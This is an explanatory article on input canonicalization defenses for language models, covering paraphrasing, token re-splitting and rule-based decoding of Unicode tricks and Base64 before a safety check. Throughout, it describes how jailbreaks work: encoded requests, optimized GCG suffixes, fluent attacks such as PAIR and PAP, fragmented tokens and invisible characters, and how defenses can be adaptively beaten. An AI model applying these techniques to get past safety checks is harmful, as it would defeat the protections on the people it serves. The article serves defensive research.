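# Input canonicalization defenses: paraphrasing, translating or decoding prompts before a safety check

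## Why rewriting a prompt might help a safety check

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often refuse a harmful request in plain words but answer the same request when a user puts it in code, in another language or inside a story. Input canonicalization is a defense that rewrites each incoming prompt into one standard form (the canonical form), usually plain English, before any safety check. The program or model that rewrites the prompt is called the normalizer, and the model that answers the user is the target model. A normalizer may paraphrase, translate or decode the prompt. All of these methods assume that a safety check will recognize a harmful request in plain words even if it would have missed the original version.

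### Refusal training, guard models and jailbreaks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) give the example of "studying", which can be a single token or split into two, "study" and "ing". During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of request.

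Models with refusal training learn to identify a request as harmful and decline to carry it out, as described in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defenses. Many developers add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers safe or unsafe. The safety check is whatever decides to refuse, which can be either the trained model or the guard model.

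A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the check. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it as submitting a modified prompt P′ to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P. Since the attacker made P′ by modifying P, a defender may be able to undo the changes and recover P.

### Why a model answers in disguise what it refuses in plain words

Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two faults in training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Competing objectives arise because a model is trained to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other, for instance by imposing rules on the reply that leave little room for a refusal. Canonicalization mainly addresses mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model learns abilities that its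 safety training doesn't cover. For example, large models learn to read Base64, a common way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. Safety training probably contained few harmful requests in Base64, so the models followed requests in Base64 that they would have refused in plain English.

To test the explanation, Wei and colleagues used it to build new attacks and ran them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own safety testing and 317 others that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. Attacks built on the two faults succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the developers. In variations of the Base64 attack, encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer. This suggests that the main problem is the form of the input, which canonicalization changes.

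Those models and percentages are long out of date, but later papers still use the explanation. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreak techniques, uses it to account for encodings, misspellings and other surface tricks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends it with the hypothesis that techniques that fail individually can succeed in combination, because together they move a prompt further from anything in safety training. Even a change of tense or language can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer, according to earlier work reviewed in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025).

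Developers can respond by widening safety training until it covers every form of input the model can read. Wei and colleagues called for something close to this under the name of safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They warned that larger models might make the mismatch worse. Canonicalization requires less work because it rewrites unusual inputs into a form that safety training already handles. The parity requirement still applies, however, because the normalizer has to read whatever the target model can read.

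### Same meaning, same safety

Broomfield and colleagues formalized this intuition. They consider a one-to-one link between two sets of inputs, such as English instructions and their Welsh translations. The link is structural if the two inputs in every linked pair have the same meaning and harmfulness. A system is safe with respect to that link if a safe response to either input in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. It solves the structural safety problem for a class of links, such as all translations, if this holds for every link in the class.

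Their experiments suggest that 2024 models fell well short. The team sent the same harmful content either in a single message or over several turns of a conversation. Averaged over all models, the two formats succeeded at similar rates, 21.0% and 24.1%, but often with different attacks. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single message.

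The definition deliberately excludes some jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works through competing objectives usually adds instructions, which changes the prompt's meaning, so it has no harmless-looking counterpart with the same content. A normalizer may still help by dropping the added instructions, but structural safety doesn't guarantee that it will. Broomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure whether two prompts mean the same thing. They accept either a clearly specified transformation, such as translation, or a high similarity score from a model that compares texts.

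### What the normalizer has to achieve

Broomfield and colleagues define the normalizer as a map C that takes any prompt P to a canonical prompt C(P), of a kind well represented in both pretraining and safety training. They chose plain English text as the canonical form based on their own tests. Across six models, harmful requests in plain text succeeded between 1% and 10% of the time. On GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of the six to plain-text requests, one method that encoded the request across several images succeeded 50% of the time.

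For the defense to stop a disguised harmful request, two conditions must hold:

- C recovers the request, so that C(P) still asks for the harmful thing.
- The safety check rejects the recovered request.

An invented example shows how they combine. Suppose that 1,000 disguised harmful prompts arrive and that C recovers the request in 90% of them. The check rejects 95% of the recovered requests. It also rejects 10% of the rest, perhaps because a suspicious word survived. Then

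share blocked = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.855 + 0.010 = 0.865,

or 86.5%. A perfect check would raise this only to 91%, because C would still lose some requests, and a perfect normalizer would raise it only to 95%. The figure also assumes an attacker who gives up after one attempt. If five variants of a request each had an independent 13.5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 52% of the time. Real variants are not independent, but the direction is right: a block rate that looks respectable on a fixed list of prompts can mean rather little against someone who keeps trying.

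### Replacing the prompt or only checking it

What happens to the 135 prompts that pass depends on what the system does next, and here the defenses divide into two designs.

In a replacing design, the target model receives and answers only the rewritten prompt. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) is a recent example, in which a transformation T turns the prompt p into p′ = T(p) and the model M returns the response r = M(p′). In a checking design, the system uses the rewritten prompt only to decide whether to refuse. In the Structure Rewriting Guardrail of Broomfield and colleagues, the model first responds to the rewritten prompt C(P), and a detector looks for a refusal in that response. If it finds none, the model answers the original prompt P.

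In the invented example, C recovered the request from 45 of the 135 prompts but the check failed to reject it, so both designs are exposed to those prompts. C did not recover the request from the other 90. If C loses the harmful part entirely and produces an innocent question, the target model in a replacing design answers that question, and the attacker gets nothing useful. In a checking design, the innocent question passes the check and the target model receives the disguised original. The only remaining defense is the target model's own refusal training, which the disguise was made to defeat.

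C can also fail by copying the disguise unchanged. Replacing the original prompt with the rewritten one then offers no advantage, because the rewritten one is just as dangerous.

The trade-off is reversed for legitimate users. In a replacing design, any mistake the normalizer makes can affect their answer, for example by losing a detail, mangling a piece of code or causing the model to answer a Tamil question in English. A checking design answers the original prompt if the rewritten version passes the check. It costs more to run, because a harmless prompt needs three calls (to rewrite it, test the rewritten version and answer the original), compared with two for a replacing design that relies on the target model's own refusals.

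Broomfield and colleagues reason that because C preserves meaning, a safe response to C(P) guarantees a safe response to P. This follows if C preserves the meaning of every prompt, but that is harder to establish for prompts written specifically so that C changes their meaning.

### Two ancestors

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. MITRE's *CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that validate an input before they canonicalize it. In its example, a program that should open files only in one approved folder checks that the file path begins with the folder's name, and then works out where the path leads. A path that begins with the approved name and continues with the symbol for "up one level" can pass the check and lead outside the folder. The remedy is to work out the real path first and check that. MITRE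 adds that a program should not decode the same input twice, because the second decoding can introduce something dangerous after the check.

The rule also applies to prompts, with two complications. First, file paths follow exact rules, so a program can compute the canonical path with certainty, but no such procedure exists for the meaning of a paragraph. Second, MITRE's corrected code returns the same path it checked, as in a replacing design, whereas a checking design validates the rewritten text and then gives the target model the original. The model can often decode the original by itself, so something very like the second decoding that MITRE warns against happens after the check.

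The other source of this idea is image recognition, where pixel changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to remove such changes before classification. They cropped and rescaled images, compressed them as JPEGs, and in one method rebuilt each picture from small patches of clean photographs. Their best defense eliminated 90% of strong attacks when the attacker had no access to the model, and 60% when the attacker knew the model but not the defense.

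Transforming images before classification worked less well against an attacker who knew about the defense. The attacks of the time followed the gradient, a calculation of which pixel changes would push the classifier towards a mistake, and the transformations broke that calculation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got around this with a simple approximation. Because a transformed image looks much like the original, they applied the transformation as usual when running the classifier, but computed the gradient as if it had changed nothing. For random transformations, they averaged over many draws. Accuracy under the strongest of the defenses from Guo and colleagues fell to 0%. Of nine defenses from a single conference, Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023)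 explains that the original intuition misled people because breaking the gradient makes harmful images harder to find but does not eliminate them.

One of their cases, Defense-GAN, is especially close to canonicalization. It replaced each image with the nearest one that an image generator could produce. Athalye and colleagues found misleading images that the generator could itself produce, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. The parallel for text is a harmful request already written in plain English that the check does not recognize as harmful.

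Jain and colleagues knew this record when they proposed paraphrasing as the textual equivalent of image preprocessing, but they thought text might go better because tokens, unlike pixels, don't vary smoothly. Searching for an effective string of tokens therefore took about five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking an image. A defense that multiplies this computation further may be useful in practice even if it can be broken in principle. They cautioned that better search methods could remove the advantage. Text also gives attackers more freedom than images do, because they can write a different prompt instead of one that looks almost the same as the original.

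### Attacks and measures used in the tests

Four attacks recur in evaluations of these defenses.

- GCG searches automatically, guided by gradients, for an optimized suffix, a mostly unreadable string that prevents refusal when it follows a request.
- PAIR uses a second language model to write a jailbreak and revise it after each failure.
- AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks from handwritten templates.
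- PAP restates a request with techniques of persuasion.

The last three produce fluent jailbreaks, disguised requests in ordinary readable language, which leave a normalizer no gibberish to remove.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. In Mazeika and colleagues' version, a classifier scores each answer 1 if it exhibits the harmful behavior and 0 otherwise, and the rate is the average score. The defense success rate is one minus the attack success rate. The false positive rate measures over-refusal. It is the share of harmless prompts that a system refuses or flags. The attack success rate and false positive rate need to be read together, since a system that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero.

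Comparisons between papers need even more caution. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the crude word-matching measures of earlier work, changing only the number of tokens the model generates could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. Broomfield and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of its runs gets a harmfulness score above zero, which is a stricter test of a defense than a single run. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 20 attacks on 11 models and found that a low success rate can mean only that the model could not carry out the disguised request, so a weak model may look safe.

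What the attacker knew also matters. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an adversary builds after the defense is fully specified, using that knowledge. Many evaluations do not include one. The experiments in *AlcaTRAz*, for example, use fixed attacks from people who did not know about the defense. Image preprocessing once looked strong under the same condition.

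## Paraphrasing the prompt and breaking up its tokens

The simplest normalizer uses a second language model to restate the prompt in different words. Jain and colleagues tested this in 2023, along with a milder method that changes only how the tokenizer divides the text. Later papers often include both as standard baselines, under the names "paraphrase" and "retokenization".

The team tested both defenses against GCG, the automated suffix search. GCG ran for 500 steps, with a budget of 513,000 model evaluations, to find 20-token suffixes that worked on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The team then measured how often these two models, and others that the search had not used, answered harmful requests with and without the suffix. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of about thirty stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". Mazeika and colleagues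 later criticized this crude word matching. Itrates a rambling answer with no useful content as a success, and an answer that carries out the request while remarking that it is illegal as a failure.

Newer models have replaced all the models in these tests, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The differences between the tested models are still informative, because some refused harmful requests much more often than others to begin with.

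### How a paraphrase removes a suffix

The paraphraser was GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. It received a one-line instruction to paraphrase the sentences that followed and could write at most 100 tokens. The target model answered only the paraphrase, which replaced the original prompt.

An optimized suffix rarely survives paraphrasing because GCG's search keeps whichever tokens make a refusal less likely, whether or not they mean anything together. The suffix's effect therefore depends on particular tokens in a particular order, and a paraphraser changes the wording while preserving the meaning. In most cases, GPT-3.5 restated the harmful request in ordinary English and left out the suffix. In one published example, Vicuna complied with a request for a plan to break into a computer network when the suffix followed it, but refused a paraphrase that asked for the same thing.

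Cruder changes than paraphrasing can also disable a suffix. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that randomly deleting part of a prompt, or inserting and swapping characters, can significantly reduce attack success. Paraphrasing has the advantage of producing a readable prompt.

Jain and colleagues measured these attack success rates:

| Model | Plain harmful request | With suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased |
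|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

On Vicuna, paraphrasing canceled the suffix's entire effect, and no attack that had failed on the original prompt succeeded on the paraphrase. On Guanaco, the suffix raised the success rate by 0.65, and paraphrasing removed 0.63 of that increase, or 97%.

Paraphrasing could do little for Alpaca, because the model already answered 95% of harmful requests written in plain words, and the suffix raised that rate by only one percentage point. A canonicalization defense works only if the normalizer recovers the request and the safety check rejects it. With Alpaca, the first condition held but the second mostly didn't. Guanaco falls in between. It answered about a third of harmful requests both before the disguise was added and after the paraphraser removed it.

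Paraphrasing therefore restores only the refusals that a model already had. Anyone testing a paraphraser needs to compare its results with the success rate of plain harmful requests, since the final attack success rate mostly reflects the target model's training. Training the missing refusals into a model proved hard. The team trained Alpaca for 500 more steps, with refusals as the correct answers to harmful prompts, which made up about one prompt in five. Afterwards it still answered 89% of plain harmful requests. Paraphrasing can restore more refusals on later models, such as the six that Broomfield and colleagues tested, which refused the great majority of plain harmful requests.

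### A paraphraser can refuse, or answer

After paraphrasing, the attack success rate on Alpaca fell 0.07 below the rate for plain requests, a drop that removing the suffix cannot explain. It happened because GPT-3.5, the paraphraser, had its own refusal training and sometimes declined to paraphrase harmful requests. An attacker therefore has to get past two models, and for a target like Alpaca the paraphraser's refusals account for nearly all the protection. A cautious paraphraser can also block harmless prompts that sound dangerous, even if the target model would have answered them.

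To measure how much the defense worsens answers for ordinary users, the team used AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. A strong language model compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Paraphrasing the instructions reduced performance by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by about 15% for Guanaco.

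Part of the loss probably occurred because GPT-3.5, on rare occasions, answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. The target model, Vicuna, then received that answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasers are models trained to follow instructions, so they can easily follow one they are supposed to restate. Later versions of the defense word the paraphrasing instruction more strictly. The one in *LightDefense* (2025), for example, asks for only the paraphrase.

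Stricter wording doesn't prevent the loss of detail, because a long prompt can't fit within a 100-token limit without losing something. The team also expected larger losses when a prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate, because their exact wording and layout matter.

For these reasons, Jain and colleagues thought that the most realistic use of a paraphraser was behind a detector, so that only suspicious prompts are rewritten. Their detector measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to a text. For a prompt of n tokens,

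log perplexity = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens).

A string of unrelated tokens has a very high perplexity. The team set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so it flagged none of those requests. It flagged nearly every prompt with an optimized suffix, but also about 6% of harmless AlpacaEval prompts, or 9% with a stricter filter that examined ten tokens at a time.

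A filter that flags 9% of harmless prompts might be acceptable if those prompts are paraphrased, but not if they are refused. If paraphrasing lowers performance by 10% to 15% and only 9% of prompts are paraphrased, the average loss is around 1%. This assumes that paraphrasing degrades performance no more on flagged prompts than on others, which is doubtful for things like code or unusual names. Paraphrasing only flagged prompts also gives up any protection that paraphrasing might offer against fluent jailbreaks, since their ordinary wording gets them through the filter.

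### Whether secrecy and computing cost protect the paraphraser

With full access to a paraphraser, the team could make it pass an adversarial string on to the target model. But they argued that secrecy and the computation an attack requires would still protect a deployed system.

An attacker usually can't access the parameters of a commercial model, and may not know which paraphraser rewrites its prompts or what instruction that paraphraser follows. The team pointed to Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID as systems whose security depends largely on secret parameters. They argued that defending a model against disguised prompts is of little interest if its parameters are public, because anyone can remove its refusals by training it further. They concluded that resisting an attacker who knows everything is worth aiming for but too strict a standard for judging practical defenses.

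One argument for these defenses is that searching for an attack already takes a lot of computing power, and a defense can make it take more than many attackers have. Tests of the perplexity filter gave some evidence for this. When the team changed the search to look for suffixes that were both effective and low in perplexity, they struggled to find any that were both. As they gave perplexity more weight, the attack's success rate fell to about that of harmful requests with no suffix.

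This evidence supports the filter more than the paraphraser. The team reported that existing search methods were good enough to attack a paraphraser when the attacker had its parameters, so its protection depends mainly on keeping those parameters secret. That secrecy offers limited protection, because suffixes found on open models can often transfer to commercial models that the attacker cannot inspect. The team left it to future work to test whether strings that defeat an open paraphraser also defeat a hidden one. Neither the filter nor the paraphraser does much against a fluent jailbreak written by hand.

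### Splitting the same text into smaller tokens

Retokenization is meant to disrupt an optimized suffix without changing any letters in the prompt. It interferes with byte-pair encoding (BPE), the method many language models use to divide text into tokens. BPE relies on a merge table, a ranked list of pairs of adjacent pieces that the tokenizer may join. Developers build the table by repeatedly joining the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text. The tokenizer splits a new word into single characters, then repeatedly applies the highest-ranked merge available until none remain.

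Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, illustrate this with the word "unrelated":

1. The word starts as nine characters: u, n, r, e, l, a, t, e, d.
2. The tokenizer joins "r" and "e", then "a" and "t", then "e" and "d", which gives u, n, re, l, at, ed.
3. It joins "u" and "n", then "at" and "ed", which gives un, re, l, ated.
4. It joins "re" and "l", then "rel" and "ated", which gives un, related.
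5. It joins these two into the single token "unrelated".

Standard BPE always splits the same text into the same tokens, but BPE-dropout makes the split random. At each step, the tokenizer lists every possible merge and removes each one with probability p. It applies the highest-ranked merge left, then lists the possible merges again. It stops when every listed merge has been removed. One run might split "unrelated" into un, rel, ated, and another into u, n, relate, d. Setting p to 0 gives the default tokens, and setting it to 1 gives single characters.

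Even moderate values of p break up many words. In the last step above, only one merge is available, so at p = 0.4 the tokenizer has a 40% chance of stopping there and leaving the word in two pieces. It can also stop earlier, so "unrelated" ends up as a single token at most 60% of the time.

Provilkov and colleagues designed the method for training translation models. They mostly used p = 0.1 during training, so that a model would train on the same word split in several ways, and went back to the default tokens when the model was in use. Retokenization does the reverse, applying random splits only in use, to a model trained on default tokens. Jain and colleagues had some reason to expect models to work with such splits, because earlier work had found that broken tokens made little difference to the output of LLaMA, the model family on which Vicuna, Guanaco and Alpaca are based. They suggested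 that misspellings in the training text had already exposed LLaMA to such tokens.

They tried values of p from 0.2 to 0.8 and averaged four runs of each, because the splits are random. The best value for Vicuna and Guanaco was 0.4, which gave these attack success rates:

| Model | Plain request, default tokens | Plain request, split tokens | With suffix, default tokens | With suffix, split tokens |
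|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Retokenization helped, but much less than paraphrasing. It removed about 37% of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and 67% on Guanaco, compared with 100% and 97% for paraphrasing. This makes sense because a paraphrase usually deletes the suffix, while retokenization leaves its text in the prompt.

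Falcon's rate rose from 0.70 to 0.78, but this is probably weak evidence about the effect of retokenization. The suffix had never worked on Falcon, which answered fewer requests with it than without it. Like Alpaca, Falcon also refused few plain requests, so a defense had few refusals to restore.

Some of the measured protection may come from models failing to understand the prompt. In one example at p = 0.8, Vicuna apologized and said it wasn't sure what the user was asking. The scoring method counts this as a failed attack because the reply contains "I'm sorry". In a later test on small models, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that retokenization reduced average attack success to nearly 0.2 for most attacks, but the models' answers showed that it also affected their understanding of the prompts. The StableLM family remained fairly vulnerable, with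 success rates between 0.2 and 0.6.

Jain and colleagues also tried a suffix adapted to the splitting. With split tokens, it did far worse than the original suffix on Vicuna (0.11 against 0.52), about the same on Guanaco and slightly better on Falcon. This is a weak test, because the search for the adapted suffix ran on default tokens. With more computation, an attacker could average over many random tokenizations during the search, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomized image defenses.

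On harmless prompts, retokenization lowered scores about as much as paraphrasing did. Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%, relative losses of 12% and 8%. Unlike paraphrasing, retokenization needs no second model. In tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) reported generation times of 1.09 times the undefended model's with retokenization and 1.67 times with paraphrasing. Average answer quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.5 with retokenization and 3.3 with paraphrasing. A defense that only adds a safety reminder to the prompt scored 4.0 and took almost no extra time.

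### Why split tokens can weaken refusals

Retokenization differs from the other defenses in this family because it randomizes the input instead of standardizing it. The default tokens are already a standard form, and BPE-dropout replaces them with one of an enormous number of random alternatives. If models answer disguised requests because safety training covered too few forms of input, splitting the tokens could make a harmful request less familiar and the model less likely to refuse it.

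Splitting a prompt's tokens may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. With split tokens, Vicuna answered 11% of harmful requests that had no adversarial suffix, compared with 6% on default tokens. The evidence is thin, since Guanaco's rate rose by only two percentage points and Falcon's fell by five. After checking by hand that the answers were coherent, the researchers concluded that models trained to refuse properly tokenized requests were worse at refusing when something disrupted the tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) later supported this conclusion, finding that Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 tended to comply with harmful requests least often on the default tokens.

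Models can stop refusing in this way because they still understand split text fairly well. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on randomly split prompts from 20 benchmarks. On average, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73%. On AlpacaEval, where each model's normal answers set the baseline at 50, scores fell by only 2 to 6 points.

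They then tested how the Llama model interprets split words. It succeeded 92% of the time when asked to repeat a word and correct any typos, but it did little better than chance at telling a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens from a real misspelling. A retokenized prompt resembles a badly misspelled one to such a model. The tolerance for split words appears during instruction tuning. Models with only pretraining also recognized the words, but when continuing the text they imitated the supposed misspellings and produced nonsense.

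Most of this evidence is in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly a quarter of its performance on average (23.7%), while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Performance in English was comparatively stable, and the largest drops tended to be in languages that the tokenizer already divides into more pieces per word. A service that chose its dropout rate on English prompts could therefore harm answers in other languages without noticing.

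Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of the main comparison because Qwen's default tokens for them were already close to single characters. Retokenization can barely split prompts in these languages any further, so it should offer little protection.

### Training models on split text

As a remedy, Jain and colleagues suggested also using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning, so that models learn to refuse harmful requests however the tokenizer splits them. Later work partly supports this idea. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found that random splits reduced the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8% if it had trained only on default tokens. Training on varied splits largely prevented this loss without reducing accuracy on default tokens or slowing inference.

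A model trained with a method that favored some splits over others handled random splits, but when an attacker could pick the worst split for each question, it did noticeably worse than models trained with more even sampling. The tasks were word puzzles and multiple-choice questions, so the results show that a model can learn to understand split text reliably, but not that it can learn to refuse harmful requests written that way.

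Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, studied refusals directly. They searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. Developers' private datasets may differ, but the result fits the idea that models refuse fragmented prompts less often because they have not trained on them. The experiments changed characters in the text, which breaks up tokens as a side effect. The findings therefore apply only indirectly to retokenization, which leaves the text unchanged.

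To supply the missing examples, the researchers fragmented half of the harmful prompts in a fine-tuning set, paired them with refusals and trained models from five families. Attack success fell in three families, but the models also refused more harmless prompts. For Gemma 3 4B, attack success fell from 14.0% to 1.5%, while refusals of harmless test prompts rose from 6.0% to 66.8%. The model seems to have learned to refuse far more prompts regardless of their content.

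A second training method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, avoided most of this over-refusal but didn't reliably reduce attack success. Li and colleagues used fine-tuning that adjusts relatively few parameters, so more extensive training might work better. Their results were more encouraging when they let Qwen3 4B reason before answering, which cut attack success from 5.5% to 1.5% of 200 prompts. They suggest that the model reconstructs the meaning of the broken words before it decides whether to refuse, which is close to what a normalizer does. The difference is only eight prompts on one small model, so the result needs a larger test.

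## Undoing character tricks and encodings by rule

Some disguises follow fixed rules, so a program can reverse them without understanding the text. Base64, for example, uses a published table, and anyone with the same table can recover the original request exactly. A rule-based normalizer uses no language model. It runs a fixed list of steps on each prompt and passes the result to the safety check. A full pipeline has five steps:

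1. Replace stylistic variants of a character with the ordinary character.
2. Replace letters from other alphabets that look like Latin letters.
3. Remove invisible characters.
4. Find and decode Base64, URL encoding and any other listed encoding.
5. Repeat until nothing changes or the program reaches a depth limit.

### Variant, look-alike and invisible characters

The Unicode standard assigns a number to each character, and often several numbers to what a reader would call the same letter. For example, it has an ordinary A, a wide A for use alongside Chinese and Japanese characters, and a bold A for mathematics. People read all three as A, but a tokenizer usually turns them into different tokens, and a guard model's training data may include few examples of the rarer ones.

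The first step uses NFKC, a procedure in the Unicode standard that replaces variant characters with their ordinary equivalents. The wide and bold versions of A become A, and the single character "ﬁ" becomes f and i. NFKC also joins a letter and a separate accent mark into one accented character if Unicode has one, and running it again on the result changes nothing.

NFKC does not merge look-alikes from different alphabets. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а look identical in most fonts, but Unicode treats them as separate letters because they belong to different writing systems. The Cyrillic р looks like a Latin p but stands for an r sound, so merging the two everywhere would corrupt Russian text. Merging look-alikes therefore requires a separate table. The Unicode Consortium publishes one for spotting deceptive names, but it is meant for comparing two strings, not for producing readable text.

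NFKC also leaves some invisible characters in place. One is the zero-width space, which marks a possible line break. Inserted in the middle of a word, it changes the tokens and prevents an exact match with a list of suspicious words. The third step deletes such characters.

### Decoding "Hello World"

Base64 represents every three bytes of data as four characters from a 64-character alphabet, so each character carries six bits. To decode "SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ=", a program looks up the first four characters, S, G, V and s, which have the values 18, 6, 21 and 44. It writes these as six-bit numbers, joins them into 24 bits, and divides the result into three bytes, which are the letters "Hel". The next groups give "lo ", "Wor" and "ld", and the equals sign fills out the last group. URL encoding is simpler and writes a byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, so a space becomes %20.

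The table below shows a harmless prompt at each step. The prompt starts with a fullwidth T, its first "a" is Cyrillic, and a zero-width space splits the Base64 text.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Prompt as received | Ｔrаnslate into French: SGVs[zero-width space]bG8gV29ybGQ= |
| NFKC | Trаnslate into French: SGVs[zero-width space]bG8gV29ybGQ= |
| Folding look-alikes | Translate into French: SGVs[zero-width space]bG8gV29ybGQ= |
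| Removing invisible characters | Translate into French: SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ= |
| Decoding Base64 | Translate into French: Hello World |

Without these steps, a guard model receives a request to translate a string it may be unable to decode. If so, it has to classify the prompt by the few readable words around the string, which would be the same whatever the string contained. After decoding, it can classify the greeting itself.

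The order of the steps matters because a step run too early can miss encoded text or corrupt it. If the program had looked for Base64 first, it would have found two fragments of 4 and 12 characters, and a rule that ignores anything shorter than 16 would have skipped both. "Hello％20World", written with a wide percent sign, contains no URL encoding until NFKC has replaced that sign with an ordinary one. Many text filters also convert everything to lower case. This has to happen after decoding because Base64 distinguishes capitals from small letters, and the lower-case version of the example string no longer decodes to readable text.

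Decoded text may itself be encoded or altered. For example, "U0dWc2JHOD0=" decodes to "SGVsbG8=", which decodes to "Hello". The program needs two passes to reach "Hello" and a third to confirm that nothing else changes. Decoded text may also contain wide letters or invisible characters, so each pass should run all the steps.

MITRE's warning against decoding twice is about decoding after the check, so a program can decode repeatedly beforehand as long as the check runs on the final text. But if a depth limit stops the program after three layers and a fourth remains, the check runs on an encoded string that the target model may be able to read. A cautious system would treat a prompt that reaches the limit as suspicious.

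### What decoding added in Reflex-Guard

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the decoding step. It describes a small guard that runs on the operator's own computer. The guard's preprocessor looks for Base64, decodes it and adds the marker "DECODED". An embedding model then turns the text into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The guard blocks prompts whose probability is at or above a threshold, normally 0.25, and passes the rest to the target model.

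The team tested it on 100 harmful prompts encoded in Base64. The guard caught all 100 with the decoding step but only 7 without it, and the average estimated probability fell from 0.63 to 0.09. Preprocessing took less than 0.1 milliseconds per request, compared with about 35 milliseconds for the embedding.

Ahmed and colleagues reported no test on harmless prompts in Base64. Their harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, so the experiment shows that decoding exposes harmful content, but not that the guard lets an encoded greeting through. The false positive figures are hard to reconcile. The best classifier had a precision of 95.2%, so about one in twenty of the prompts it flagged was harmless. Yet the team also reports that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, which would rule out false alarms on those prompts at a threshold of 0.25.

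The published detection rule is much too broad. It slides a four-character window along the prompt and reports Base64 if all four characters are letters, digits, plus signs, slashes or equals signs. Any ordinary word of four or more letters therefore triggers it, such as "What" in "What is the capital of France?"

Trying to decode each match and discarding failures would prevent many of these mistakes, but not all. A program could leave "What" alone because it decodes to bytes that are not valid text, but "file" decodes to three printable characters, "~)^". The team's working code presumably has stricter conditions than the formula, since a guard that garbled most English sentences would be unlikely to score so well on ordinary prompts. A sensible rule would require a longer string, a length that fits the encoding, and a result that looks like language.

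Reflex-Guard also looks for two other kinds of disguise without rewriting them. It caught all 60 prompts containing noise of the kind found in optimized suffixes. Attackers search for such suffixes to change a target model's behavior, so there is no particular reason for them to fool a separate classifier. The guard did worse on DrAttack, which hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template, and caught none of 60 such prompts at the normal threshold. The paper reports catching all of them at a threshold of 0.03, but also gives their typical scores as 0.019 to 0.023, which would be too low to trigger it.

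### Sending disguised commands to a person

A defense can normalize text without relying on the result being correct. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as reading files and running commands. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or tool, and the agent may follow them. ClawGuard therefore checks each action against lists of permitted and forbidden commands, files and internet addresses before the agent carries it out, and asks the user to approve anything on neither list.

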